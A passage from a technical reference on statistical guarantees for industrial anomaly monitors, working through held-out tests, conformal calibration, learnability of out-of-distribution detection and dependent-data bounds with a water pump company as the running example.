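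The company has only 60 abnormal episodes. If it uses 50 for fitting and 10 for the test, even a perfect result only limits the miss rate to 26%. With an even split, a perfect result limits it to 9.5%, or to 13.6% if the company uses the 30 held-out episodes to choose among its four rules. Hoeffding's inequality gave 27% for the same comparison. The engineers also can't repair a monitor that did badly and get a valid bound by testing it again on the same episodes, because those episodes have then influenced the design.

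The engineers can keep all 60 abnormal episodes for the test if they fit the monitor on normal operation alone, on simulated failures, or on records from other companies. Such a monitor may be worse at telling failures from normal operation, but testing it on all 60 episodes gives stronger evidence about its performance than testing on fewer.

### Setting a threshold from normal data

Engineers often have a score they trust and only need to set the threshold. Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021), in *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, study how to do this for a chosen false-alarm rate. They cite a survey of 460 anaesthetists who had deliberately switched off an alarm device, 68% of whom said that one reason was too many false alarms. If the acceptable rate is 5%, the threshold should be the 95% quantile, which is the score that 95% of normal readings stay below. The engineers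 estimate it by sorting a sample of normal scores and taking the one at the 95% mark. They need to know how large the sample must be for the true false-alarm rate to lie between 4% and 6%, with 95% confidence.

Umsonst and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the required sample size. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, from 1956, limits the gap between the sample's distribution and the true one at every threshold at once. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the mean and variance of the false-alarm rate at the chosen rank. Neither inequality depends on how the scores are distributed. The binomial method treats each normal reading as a trial that either raises an alarm or does not, much like the test of a finished monitor. Their formulas give the following sample sizes.

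| Method | Normal samples for 95% confidence | For 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 18,460 | 38,020 |
| Chebyshev | 9,499 | 474,999 |
| Binomial | 2,180 | 5,900 |

The binomial method needs the fewest samples in both cases. Chebyshev's inequality needs very large samples at high confidence because its sample size is inversely proportional to the permitted chance of failure. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality uses more samples than necessary for a single threshold, but it lets the engineers move the threshold after seeing the data. All three formulas would work equally well for a threshold set on abnormal episodes, but even the smallest sample size they require is 36 times the number of abnormal episodes the company has.

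In simulation, Umsonst and colleagues set 1,000 thresholds using the binomial sample size and tested each on a million new scores. With independent samples, about 3% of the thresholds gave a false-alarm rate outside the band, a share within the permitted 5%. A cumulative-sum detector adds up deviations over time, so each score depends on the one before. When the researchers set thresholds for this detector from samples taken in sequence, 34% gave a false-alarm rate outside the band.

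Umsonst and colleagues ran their laboratory test on a small device with two heaters, which a conventional controller held at 40 °C for a little over four hours. The score was again a cumulative sum, this time of the differences between measured and predicted temperatures. From about 13,600 scores, they drew a random training sample, used it to set the threshold, and checked the threshold on the rest. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of nine acceptable false-alarm rates from 1% to 5%. At most 4.73% of the thresholds fell outside the band, although consecutive scores were strongly correlated.

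This result confirms only that the threshold suits the rest of the same four-hour run. A random split scatters the training samples over the whole run, so nearly every test score has a training score close to it in time. A water company needs a threshold that will also work next winter, and this test doesn't show that it will. The section on dependent measurements discusses this problem further.

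### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, sets thresholds by rank. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) apply it to alarms about coming danger. They conclude that 30 recorded dangerous situations are enough to tune a warning system to a provable 5% miss rate, though under a different kind of guarantee from the one above. They acknowledge that this looks impossible by the earlier calculation, which gives even a finished monitor that catches all 30 an upper limit of 9.5% on its miss rate.

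The method uses a simulator to predict what will happen if nobody intervenes, then computes a safety score from the prediction. For the pump company, the score could be the lowest pressure predicted over the next half hour, so a low score indicates danger. The company needs records that pair each prediction with the actual outcome, but the method uses only the $M$ records with unsafe outcomes.

When a new prediction arrives, the monitor counts how many of the $M$ recorded unsafe scores are lower than the new one. Call this number $N$. The monitor computes

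$$q=\frac{N+1}{M+1}$$

and raises an alarm if $q \le 1-\varepsilon$, with a random draw to settle ties. It stays silent only if the new score is higher than nearly all the scores that preceded trouble in the past. To reach a target miss rate $\varepsilon^*$, Luo and colleagues set $\varepsilon = \varepsilon^* - 1/(M+1)$. With 60 abnormal episodes and a target of 5%, $\varepsilon$ is about 3.4%, and the monitor stays silent only when at least 58 of the 60 recorded scores are lower. This threshold leaves two recorded episodes uncaught, the two in which the simulator's prediction looked safest.

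Suppose a new abnormal episode is exchangeable with the 60 on record. Then its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 61 scores. The monitor misses the episode only if its score is among the three highest, which has probability 3/61, or 4.9%. For general $M$, the same argument bounds the miss rate by $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$. The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, and no property of the simulator or the score distribution.

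A data set can still be too small. If the number of unsafe examples, $M$, is at most $1/\varepsilon^* - 1$, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of zero or less and the monitor always raises an alarm. For a 5% target, this happens with 19 examples or fewer. Luo and colleagues find that about 1.5 times that number, roughly 30, is enough for good results.

Calibrating on the abnormal episodes alone is essential. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, illustrates this with a spam filter calibrated to an overall error rate of 5%. Averaged over eight random splits of the data, the filter made errors on 3.6% of legitimate messages and 9.1% of spam. Calibrating each class separately brought both rates close to 5%. The gap between the error rates would be far wider at the pump company, because abnormal episodes make up only 1.2% of its records.

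### The driving and grasping tests

Luo and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of recorded traffic: nuScenes, with 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and one from Lyft, with about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. An existing neural network predicted where nearby vehicles would go. The safety score was the predicted distance to the nearest vehicle, weighted so that a vehicle straight ahead counted as closer than one to the side. Because trajectories within a scene are related, the researchers randomly chose one trajectory from each scene. They repeated every experiment on 100 random splits of the data.

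Calibration used 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft. On average, the miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit and came within one or two percentage points of the target. The false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%. The researchers also deleted safe examples to make danger look more common in the training data than it was. This label shift, described earlier, hardly changed the results because the threshold depends only on the unsafe examples.

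The grasping experiment used a network that predicts the probability that a robot gripper will pick up a given synthetic object. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the warning system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, it missed 10% and the false-alarm rate fell to 4%.

Next the researchers replaced the network's prediction with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. Because random numbers carry no information about failures, the system could meet the limit only by raising an alarm nearly every time. A conformal guarantee on misses is therefore not evidence that a monitor can distinguish failures from normal operation.

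### A floor under the false-alarm rate

Luo and colleagues also prove a lower limit. Take any alarm rule that uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$ from $T$ unsafe examples, whatever the distribution. Its false-alarm rate is then at least

$$1-(1+T)\varepsilon.$$

For 60 examples and a target of 0.1%, this is 94%. The pump company would get more than 8,200 false alarms a year, and its level switch would run the pumps almost all the time.

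A new unsafe episode is equally likely to take any of the $T+1$ ranks, so a rule that raises no alarm at even one rank misses at least $1/(T+1)$ of unsafe episodes, or 1.6% with 60 examples. To get below this, the monitor can apply the rule only some of the time and otherwise raise an alarm regardless of the score. If it applies the rule with probability $\gamma$, it misses at least $\gamma/(T+1)$ of unsafe episodes. With 60 examples, a target of 0.1% requires $\gamma$ to be at most 6.1%, so the monitor also raises an alarm on at least 93.9% of normal episodes.

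Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit holds for all rules, but their proof covers only rules based on order. An engineer could extrapolate beyond the 60 recorded scores by assuming a mathematical form for their distribution. The guarantee would then depend on that assumption, and 60 episodes are too few to test it well in the extreme range where it matters. The section on plant safety addresses what miss rate a plant needs.

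### What the conformal promise averages over

How can 30 examples support a 5% guarantee when a perfect test on 30 supports only 9.5%? Write $S$ for the calibration set and $m(S)$ for the true miss rate of the monitor calibrated on it. The consultant's kind of guarantee is

$$\Pr_S\big[\,m(S)\le \varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

while the conformal one is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\,m(S)\,\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

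The conformal guarantee bounds the average miss rate over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. Some of those sets would give a monitor that misses 2% of abnormal episodes, and others would give one that misses 9%.

The pump example shows how much this matters. The threshold that leaves two of the 60 recorded episodes uncaught has an average miss rate of 3/61, or 4.9%. Now consider the hardest 5% of all abnormal episodes, meaning those with the safest-looking scores. The monitor's true miss rate is above 5% if the threshold misses all of these and some others besides, and that happens when two or fewer of the 60 recorded episodes came from the hardest 5%. The expected number is three, but two or fewer is quite common:

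$$0.95^{60}+60(0.05)(0.95)^{59}+1770(0.05)^2(0.95)^{58}\approx 0.42.$$

The 5% guarantee holds on average, but the procedure has a 42% chance of producing a monitor with a miss rate above 5%.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, raise this objection against Luo and colleagues. In their example, a robot fails when the sum of two random quantities exceeds a limit, and the failure predictor can observe only one of them. They calibrated many predictors for a 5% target, each on its own data set. On average the predictors did better than the target, but they varied so widely that many violated it. A designer usually has only one data set, and the conformal guarantee does not rule out that it will produce a predictor that violates the target.

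Luo and colleagues partly anticipated this. They argue that a driver will rarely have more than one collision in a lifetime and so has little reason to care whether the warning system's failures are correlated, but they concede that a company with a large fleet may find the guarantee less reassuring. The average is useful to the pump company too. If each missed episode costs about the same, the expected damage depends only on the average miss rate, so the company can use 4.9% to calculate it. A regulator who oversees hundreds of water companies, each with its own calibration set, could also rely on the average, because high and low miss rates would balance out across companies. But a certifier who has to approve one monitor for one town needs a guarantee for that particular monitor.

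In Luo and colleagues' tests on 100 splits of the Lyft data, a typical split missed the 6% target miss rate by nearly four percentage points. The variance was 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 0.037. Luo and colleagues call this variance very low and also offer it as evidence that the scatter is small in practice. At a target of 2%, the standard deviation was about three points, more than the target itself. Part of the scatter comes from the test sets, which were about as small as the calibration sets, but the figures still support the objection more than the reply.

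Two papers from late 2025 repeat this point. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions whether a guarantee averaged over calibration sets has any clinical relevance, since an unlucky set can give poor results. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows with synthetic data that coverage can vary so much between small calibration sets that the usual guarantee is uninformative about the predictor the user actually gets. Both recommend guarantees for the data set at hand.

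### A guarantee for the one data set

Farid and colleagues' remedy is a PAC-Bayes bound, which holds with high probability over data sets. Their drone experiment used 10,000 simulated environments to choose the prior and another 10,000 to compute the bound, so the pump company could not use it. They also describe a high-probability version of conformal prediction as computationally intractable except in very simple settings.

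That is too pessimistic about calibration on a separate set of episodes. Vovk had proved in 2012 that this form of conformal prediction already comes with a high-probability guarantee, and computing it takes one line. If the threshold leaves $k$ of $n$ calibration episodes uncaught, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds $E$ is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}E^i(1-E)^{n-i}.$$

This is the calculation that gave 42%, and with continuous scores the result is exact. The following values are for 60 abnormal episodes.

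| Recorded episodes left uncaught | Average miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 19% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 42% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 65% | 12.4% |

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5% if it sets the threshold to catch all 60 episodes. This causes more false alarms, because the threshold must catch even the abnormal episode that looked most normal. A single normal episode mislabelled as abnormal could raise the false-alarm rate to an unacceptable level.

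The limits in the last column are the same as those for a finished monitor with that many misses in its test. Vovk remarks on how close the two methods are. One uses the number of errors expected at the chosen setting, and the other uses the number observed. Conformal calibration does not get more information from 60 episodes than an ordinary test does, and it needs a smaller sample because it guarantees only an average.

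The conformal method also saves fewer unsafe examples than it first appears. Luo and colleagues write that high-confidence guarantees need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ unsafe examples, against $1/\varepsilon$ for the conformal method. To bound the miss rate at 5% with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, which they use, requires 600 examples. The exact binomial calculation requires only 59 if the monitor catches all of them, about three times the conformal minimum of 20.

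These single-data-set guarantees assume independent episodes, whereas the averaged guarantee needs only exchangeable ones. The single-data-set guarantees also require the company to decide in advance how many episodes to leave uncaught. If the engineers try several thresholds and pick the one with a tolerable false-alarm rate, the table no longer applies. They can instead use the one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which holds for all thresholds at once. It adds 16 percentage points to the observed miss rate, so with two episodes uncaught the limit rises from 10.1% to 19%.

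With more calibration data, a monitor's false-alarm rate varies less around its target, but the chance of exceeding the target remains substantial. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the exact distribution of this rate, a Beta distribution, for a threshold that flags unusual inputs to a robot. The calibration sets ranged from 30 examples, for a robot playing Jenga, to 500, for a simulated car. By that formula, the Jenga threshold had a 41% chance of flagging more normal inputs than its 10% target allowed. For the car, with a 5% target, the chance was nearly one half, but its rate would almost certainly be below 7%, while the Jenga robot's could easily be 15% or more.

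### False alarms and many tests at once

The gap between the average and the individual guarantee is much narrower for false alarms because normal data are plentiful. If the pump company holds out 2,500 normal hours and calibrates for an average false-alarm rate of 1%, its own monitor's rate will stay below about 1.4% with 95% confidence, provided the hours are independent.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal p-values to bound false-alarm rates. A conformal p-value is the rank of a new score among the normal calibration scores, counted from the most abnormal, divided by the number of calibration scores plus one. Raising an alarm at every p-value below 1% gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on average over calibration sets. The paper shows that a large fraction of users can still have a consistently higher rate because of the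 particular calibration set they drew. It therefore adjusts the p-values so that, with probability $1-\delta$ over calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is no higher than the chosen p-value threshold, for all thresholds at once. The same technique gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of any existing detector at every threshold. In the paper's experiments, the stronger guarantee sometimes reduced detection power.

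Bates and colleagues also found that combining p-values from many readings can raise the false-alarm rate. All p-values from one calibration set depend on the same random sample, so they are slightly correlated. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool weak evidence from many tests, assumes that they are independent. Suppose the pump company calibrates on 5,000 hours and then pools a year's 8,760 hourly p-values to test whether anything abnormal happened. If the test is set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the actual rate is about 16%, according to their formula for large samples. The rate is 20.5% with three times as many new readings as calibration readings, and it approaches 50% as the ratio grows. Changing the test's critical value corrects the error.

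A "normal" file may also contain failures that nobody noticed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination usually makes the test too conservative. The hidden failures occupy the extreme ranks, so a new failure looks less exceptional. The false-alarm rate then stays below its target, but the monitor detects fewer failures. If the hidden failures score as more normal than actual normal operation, the false-alarm rate can exceed its target.

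### Guarantees for each kind of fault

An average miss rate can hide a fault that the monitor always misses. To prevent this, the pump company can set a separate conformal threshold for each category of episode. Vovk proves that the averaged guarantee then holds within each category, but he advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples. If the company's 60 episodes divide evenly among six kinds of fault, each threshold is based on ten episodes. A threshold that catches all ten gives an average miss rate of 9% for that fault, with an upper limit of 26% at 95% confidence.

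Vovk also proves that the categories can't be made arbitrarily fine. When sensor readings vary continuously, no exact combination occurs twice, so a useful guarantee for each combination is impossible without further assumptions. He concludes that users with small data sets must either accept the averaged guarantee or give up formal guarantees. Luo and colleagues suggest recalibrating when conditions change, since about 50 new unsafe examples are enough. Collecting that many may be easy for a fleet of cars, but at two abnormal episodes a year the pump company would need 25 years. The section on shifting data describes conformal methods intended to work without a fresh sample.

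## Theory: unknown anomalies and dependent measurements

The bounds so far assume that the records are a fair sample of what the monitor will face, which may be false even at a pump station that never changes. Some faults may never have occurred during recording, and successive normal hours may be so similar that 5,000 of them contain far less information than 5,000 independent draws.

### Faults missing from the record

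A guarantee can cover a fault that is missing from the record. If all abnormal episodes, past and future, are independent draws from one source, a fault that accounts for 5% of them has only a 4.6% chance of not appearing among 60. Rarer faults may well be missing, but the average miss rate includes them because they come from the same source. In 1953 I. J. Good published an estimate of how often new kinds turn up, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next episode is of a new kind is roughly the share of recorded episodes whose kind occurred exactly once. If six of the company's 60 episodes are one-offs, the estimate is 10%. A monitor that the engineers froze before the test, and that caught all 60 episodes, caught these one-offs too, and its 4.9% upper limit on the miss rate allows for kinds that have not yet appeared.

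The limit does not cover faults that the source could not have produced, such as those that only the learned controller can cause. Most of the 60 episodes date from before the controller was installed. The company has only normal data for learning to detect such faults.

### What normal data cannot teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when a detector can be learned from normal readings alone. They consider a set of possible situations, each with one distribution for normal readings and another for abnormal ones. Detection is learnable if, as the normal readings accumulate, a single procedure gets as close as desired to the best detector in the family it chooses from, in every situation in the set.

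Write $\pi$ for the share of abnormal readings in operation, $a(f)$ for the false-alarm rate of detector $f$ and $m(f)$ for its miss rate. When the learner doesn't know $\pi$, Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires

$$\min_f\big[(1-\pi)\,a(f)+\pi\, m(f)\big]=(1-\pi)\min_f a(f)+\pi\min_f m(f)$$

for every $\pi$ below one. On the right, one detector may minimise false alarms and another may minimise misses. On the left, a single detector has to do both, so the condition requires that there be no trade-off between the two error rates.

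When normal and abnormal readings overlap, a detector must trade false alarms against misses. Suppose normal pressures are spread evenly between 3 and 5 bar and pressures during a failure are spread evenly between 4 and 6 bar. A detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, and one that always raises an alarm has no misses, so the right-hand side is zero. But at each pressure between 4 and 5 bar, every detector gets either the normal or the abnormal readings wrong. With $\pi$ at one half, the left-hand side is therefore 0.25.

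The learner cannot determine from normal data whether to accept missed anomalies or false alarms in the overlap, because the normal data are the same however common anomalies are. If 10% of readings are abnormal, it should treat the overlap as normal. If 90% are abnormal, it should raise an alarm there. The right choice gives a total error of 5% in either case, and the wrong choice gives 45%.

The pump company knows that failures are rare, which could rule out this example. But Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUC, which is the probability that a random normal reading gets a more normal score than a random abnormal one and does not depend on $\pi$. If one fault produces pressures between 3 and 4 bar and another produces pressures between 4 and 5 bar, the best ranking for detecting the first fault has an AUC of 0.75 against that fault but only 0.25 against the second. A learner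 cannot tell from normal data which fault will occur, so the best AUC it can guarantee is 0.5, which it achieves by giving every reading the same score.

Fang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, detection is not learnable with any family of finite VC dimension, even when normal and abnormal readings never coincide, if they can otherwise lie anywhere. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but here it means that the family is too simple for some situations. For example, a single upper limit on pressure cannot separate normal operation from failures at low pressure.

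Learning becomes possible when the number of distinct readings is finite and the family contains nearly every possible detector. Digital sensors meet the first condition, but nine features stored in 8 bits each give $2^{72}$ possible readings, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A learner that accepts only readings it has already seen would never miss a fault, but after 5,000 hours it would still raise an alarm almost all the time.

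Fang and colleagues' more practical positive result assumes that an equal mixture of normal and abnormal readings has a density between two fixed limits over a known region, and that some detector in the family makes no errors. Under these assumptions, the learned detector's error shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. The density condition excludes a fault that always produces nearly the same reading. It is close to the assumption behind minimum-volume sets, that failures spread over all the space outside normal operation. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detection method that works everywhere.

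### A known gap

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think this picture is too pessimistic. They distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if the engineers can calculate in advance a sample size large enough for every situation in the set. It is non-uniformly learnable if the procedure always stops eventually and its result is good with high probability, but nobody can say beforehand how many samples it will need. They allow any detector and assume that the learner knows $\pi$.

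| Assumption about normal and abnormal readings | Learnable without a sample size fixed in advance? | Learnable with one? |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | If the normal range is bounded |
| They never coincide, and one of the two densities varies smoothly | Yes | If the normal range is bounded |
| They never coincide, and the normal region is convex (two or more features) | No | No |
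| As above, and normal readings have a density | Yes | No, even if the normal range is bounded |

The first row gives a stronger version of the negative result. Infinitely many situations are consistent with the learner's normal readings, however many it has, and guarding against all of them causes too many false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no procedure can guarantee an expected total error below $\pi(1-\pi)$ in every such situation. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a total error of $\pi$. For the pump company, with two abnormal hours in 8,760, this means no procedure can guarantee a total error more than 0.02% lower than with no monitor.

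The second row is the most useful to an operator. If every abnormal reading is more than a distance $\tau$ from every normal one, the company can draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each normal reading in its file and raise an alarm for any reading outside the balls. No abnormal reading can fall inside a ball, so the miss rate is zero however few readings the file contains. Adding more normal readings reduces the false alarms.

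The bounded range in the last column is easy to satisfy because sensors have limits, but the sample size is a problem. Suppose the company scales its nine features to run from 0 to 1 and assumes a gap of 0.3. It can divide the space into $10^9$ cubes with a diagonal of 0.3, so that any normal reading in a cube already containing a recorded one will fall inside a ball. If normal operation could be spread over all the cubes, a standard calculation shows that about 37 billion hours would be enough for an average false-alarm rate of 1%. Real pump data probably occupy a tiny fraction of the cubes, so a few thousand hours might be enough. Nobody can know this beforehand, but non-uniform learnability roughly means in practice that the company can keep adding normal hours until a test on fresh ones gives a tolerable false-alarm rate.

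It also depends entirely on $\tau$, which the company must know in advance. The company can reject a proposed gap if one of the 60 recorded failures lies too close to normal operation, but it cannot use those failures to confirm the gap for faults that have never happened. A valve that wears out gradually may leave no gap in the early stages of wear. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. That is plausible, though they leave open how the methods used in practice relate to their own.

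### A known share of unlabelled faults

An operator's archive may contain unlabelled faults. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to use such an archive to guarantee a detection rate without any labelled anomalies. The method needs a clean sample of normal readings, an unlabelled sample in which a known share $\pi$ of readings is abnormal, and a detector that gives every reading a score.

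Let $F_0(x)$, $F_a(x)$ and $F_m(x)$ be the shares of normal, abnormal and unlabelled readings that score at most $x$. Since the unlabelled sample is a mixture,

$$F_a(x)=\frac{F_m(x)-(1-\pi)F_0(x)}{\pi}.$$

The engineers estimate both terms on the right from the samples, and then choose the highest threshold at which the estimated share of missed anomalies, $F_a$, is at most a chosen level $q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true miss rate is at most $q+\varepsilon$ if each sample contains more than

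$$\frac12\,\ln\!\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

readings. For a share of 1%, 95% confidence and an $\varepsilon$ of 5%, this comes to about 35 million readings in each sample. For the pump company's two hours in 8,760, it is 67 billion. The estimate subtracts two nearly equal curves and divides the difference by $\pi$, so at a share of 1% it multiplies any sampling error about a hundredfold.

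The theorem requires much more data than the method seems to need. In one simulation with nine features and an anomaly share of 1%, Liu and colleagues aimed to detect 98% of anomalies. With 10,000 readings in each sample, they detected 93% on average. The theorem would have required 6.4 million readings to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached. With 100 readings in each sample, the average was 71%, so small samples reduce detection as well as loosening the bounds.

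An upper limit on $\pi$ is enough if abnormal readings tend to score higher than normal ones. But overstating $\pi$ by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points on the benchmark data. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) tested nine ways to estimate $\pi$ and found several usable, although a usable estimate is weaker than the upper limit the theorem needs. They also state that the method gives no guarantee on false alarms.

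The guarantee holds only if abnormal readings in future operation come from the same distribution as those in the archive. It therefore covers kinds of fault that occurred unnoticed in the past, but not new kinds. The 2018 paper rules out adversarial settings because an attacker can choose a new kind of anomaly.

### Synthetic anomalies

Engineers can also generate artificial anomalies to represent faults missing from the data. In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to separate normal data from a mixture of recorded anomalies and random points spread evenly over the input space.

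If all the recorded patients who are ill have high blood pressure, a classifier trained on them may call a very low reading healthy, because such readings are rare among healthy people but absent among the recorded patients. Adding random points labelled abnormal to the training data fills this empty region. It also removes abrupt jumps from the function that the network has to learn, since a continuous function cannot approximate such jumps well.

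Lau and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained network's total error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{(\ln n_{\min})^4}{n_{\min}}\right)^{\frac{s(q+1)}{d+s(q+2)}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $s$ measures how smooth the function is, $q$ measures how rarely readings fall near the boundary between the classes, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest of the normal, recorded abnormal and synthetic samples. Generating more synthetic anomalies does not raise the company's $n_{\min}$ above 60. At that value the fraction in brackets is 4.7, so the bound is vacuous unless the constant is small. Even with a million recorded anomalies, the whole expression is 0.58 when $d=9$ and $s=q=1$.

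The theorem's treatment of unknown faults matters more than its rate. It measures error on a mixture of recorded anomalies and evenly spread ones, which amounts to assuming that real unknown faults have that distribution. In nine dimensions, a region that covers half the range of every feature has 1/512 of the volume, so the evenly spread part of the mixture puts about 0.2% of its weight there. If normal operation and a new fault both lie within such a region, the network could miss the fault every time with hardly any effect on the error that the theorem bounds.

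Lau and colleagues trained detectors on normal data and one kind of anomaly from each of five datasets, then tested them on the other kinds. Adding random points to the training data as synthetic anomalies improved detection for 19 of 24 unknown kinds. For denial-of-service attacks on a computer network, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal cases, rose from 0.35 to 0.79, compared with 0.43 for random guessing. The results were more mixed for two methods based on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal data. The datasets covered network traffic, medical records, product images and harmful text, so they provide little evidence about slow faults in a running plant.

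### Hours that depend on each other

The false-alarm bounds in the earlier sections treated the 5,000 normal hours as independent draws, but pressure in one hour is a good predictor of pressure in the next. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision as the correlated readings. For an average, if the correlation between readings fades geometrically with time and is $\rho$ between neighbouring hours, the effective sample size of $n$ hours is about $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the company's 5,000 hours have an effective sample size of about 263.

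A generalisation bound covers every detector in a family, so it needs a stronger measure of dependence than correlation. The usual one is the mixing coefficient $\beta(k)$. For each possible past, knowing the whole past changes the probabilities of events at least $k$ hours later, and $\beta(k)$ is the largest such change, averaged over pasts. A process is β-mixing if $\beta(k)$ falls to zero as $k$ grows.

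Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh used this property in 2009 to extend complexity bounds to time series. According to *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019), they cut the series into $2\mu$ blocks of $a$ readings each and keep one reading per block. The analysis uses only alternate blocks, so that gaps separate the remaining $\mu$ readings and make them nearly independent. Ordinary bounds then apply with $\mu$ in place of the full sample size, and *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) calls $\mu$ the effective number of data points. Treating the blocks as independent adds $2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$ to the probability that the bound fails.

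The next table shows the effect on the pump company's false-alarm rate. The third column is the added term in Vapnik's formula for the nine-feature linear rule. The last column is the 95% upper limit for a monitor that the engineers froze beforehand and that raised no false alarms in the 5,000 hours.

| Assumption about the normal hours | Effective number | VC term | Limit for a frozen monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
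| Independent from hour to hour | 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.06% |
| Independent from day to day | 208 | 0.50 | 1.4% |
| Nearly independent after a one-day gap | 104 | 0.66 | 2.8% |
| Independent from week to week | 30 | 1.04 | 9.5% |

If weather keeps the readings dependent for a week, even the bound on false alarms becomes vacuous for the fitted rule. The frozen monitor still has a usable limit, but it is about 160 times the first limit.

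The third row also requires $\beta(24)$ to be very small. With 104 blocks, the extra chance of failure is $206\,\beta(24)$, so the coefficient must be below 0.00024 to keep the total under 5%. The row leaves out this extra chance, so it is slightly optimistic. *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) cites several methods for estimating mixing coefficients from data, but 208 days of data can hardly establish a value that small, so the company would have to assume it.

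Other bounds extend to dependent data in much the same way. *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008) bounds the error in terms of how much the learned rule changes when one training example changes. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) gives a PAC-Bayes version that, according to the paper, should be tighter in practice than bounds based on Rademacher complexity. In the PAC-Bayes formula given earlier, with a divergence of 5, replacing 5,000 examples with 104 raises the added term from 0.036 to 0.23.

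Thinning wastes most of the readings. The 2019 paper on weakly dependent data shows that much smaller samples suffice for series that satisfy Dobrushin's condition, which limits the total influence of all other readings on any one reading. It is unclear whether hourly pump readings would satisfy this condition.

Held-out tests must also account for dependence between measurements. In Umsonst and colleagues' heater experiment, a random split left nearly every test score next to a training score in time. *(β, ϖ)-stability for cross-validation and the choice of the number of folds* (2017) applies the block technique to this problem, so that training and test blocks are nearly independent. The pump company could fit its monitor on the first few months, skip a week, and test on the months that follow. The test would provide less independent evidence than a random split suggests, but it would show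 how the monitor performs on new operation.

### Counting a whole run as one data point

Instead of thinning, the company can treat a whole run as a single example, as Blohm did with simulated records and as this reference does with abnormal episodes. The readings within a run may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. Whole days also suit a water network better than single hours, because demand follows a daily cycle, so hours at night and hours at breakfast have different distributions.

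The false-alarm rate is now the share of days with at least one false alarm. For a frozen monitor with a clean record over 208 days, the upper limit is 1.4% of days, or about five days a year. If the hours had been independent, the limit would have been 0.06% of hours, or about five hours a year. Counting days instead of hours weakens the guarantee little if each false alarm switches the pumps to the fallback for the rest of the day anyway, and the limit holds even if hours within a day are dependent.

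The guarantee weakens much more if the engineers fitted the monitor to the same data. A rule that checks every hour of 208 days can produce no more patterns of alarms than on 5,000 separate hours, so the numerator under the square root in Vapnik's formula stays at about 83. But the denominator falls from 5,000 to 208, so the added term rises from 0.13 to 0.63. A monitor with no false alarms on record might then raise one on nearly two days out of three.

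For abnormal operation, an episode may still be too small a unit to count as an independent example. If the company's 60 episodes come from only 15 separate causes, it has only 15 independent examples. For a frozen monitor that caught every episode, the upper limit is then 18% on the share of causes with at least one missed episode. Treating the episodes as independent would instead give a limit of 4.9% on the share of episodes missed. At one new cause every two years, lowering the limit for causes to 5% would take 59 causes, or nearly 120 years of records.

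## Theory: guarantees when the data shift

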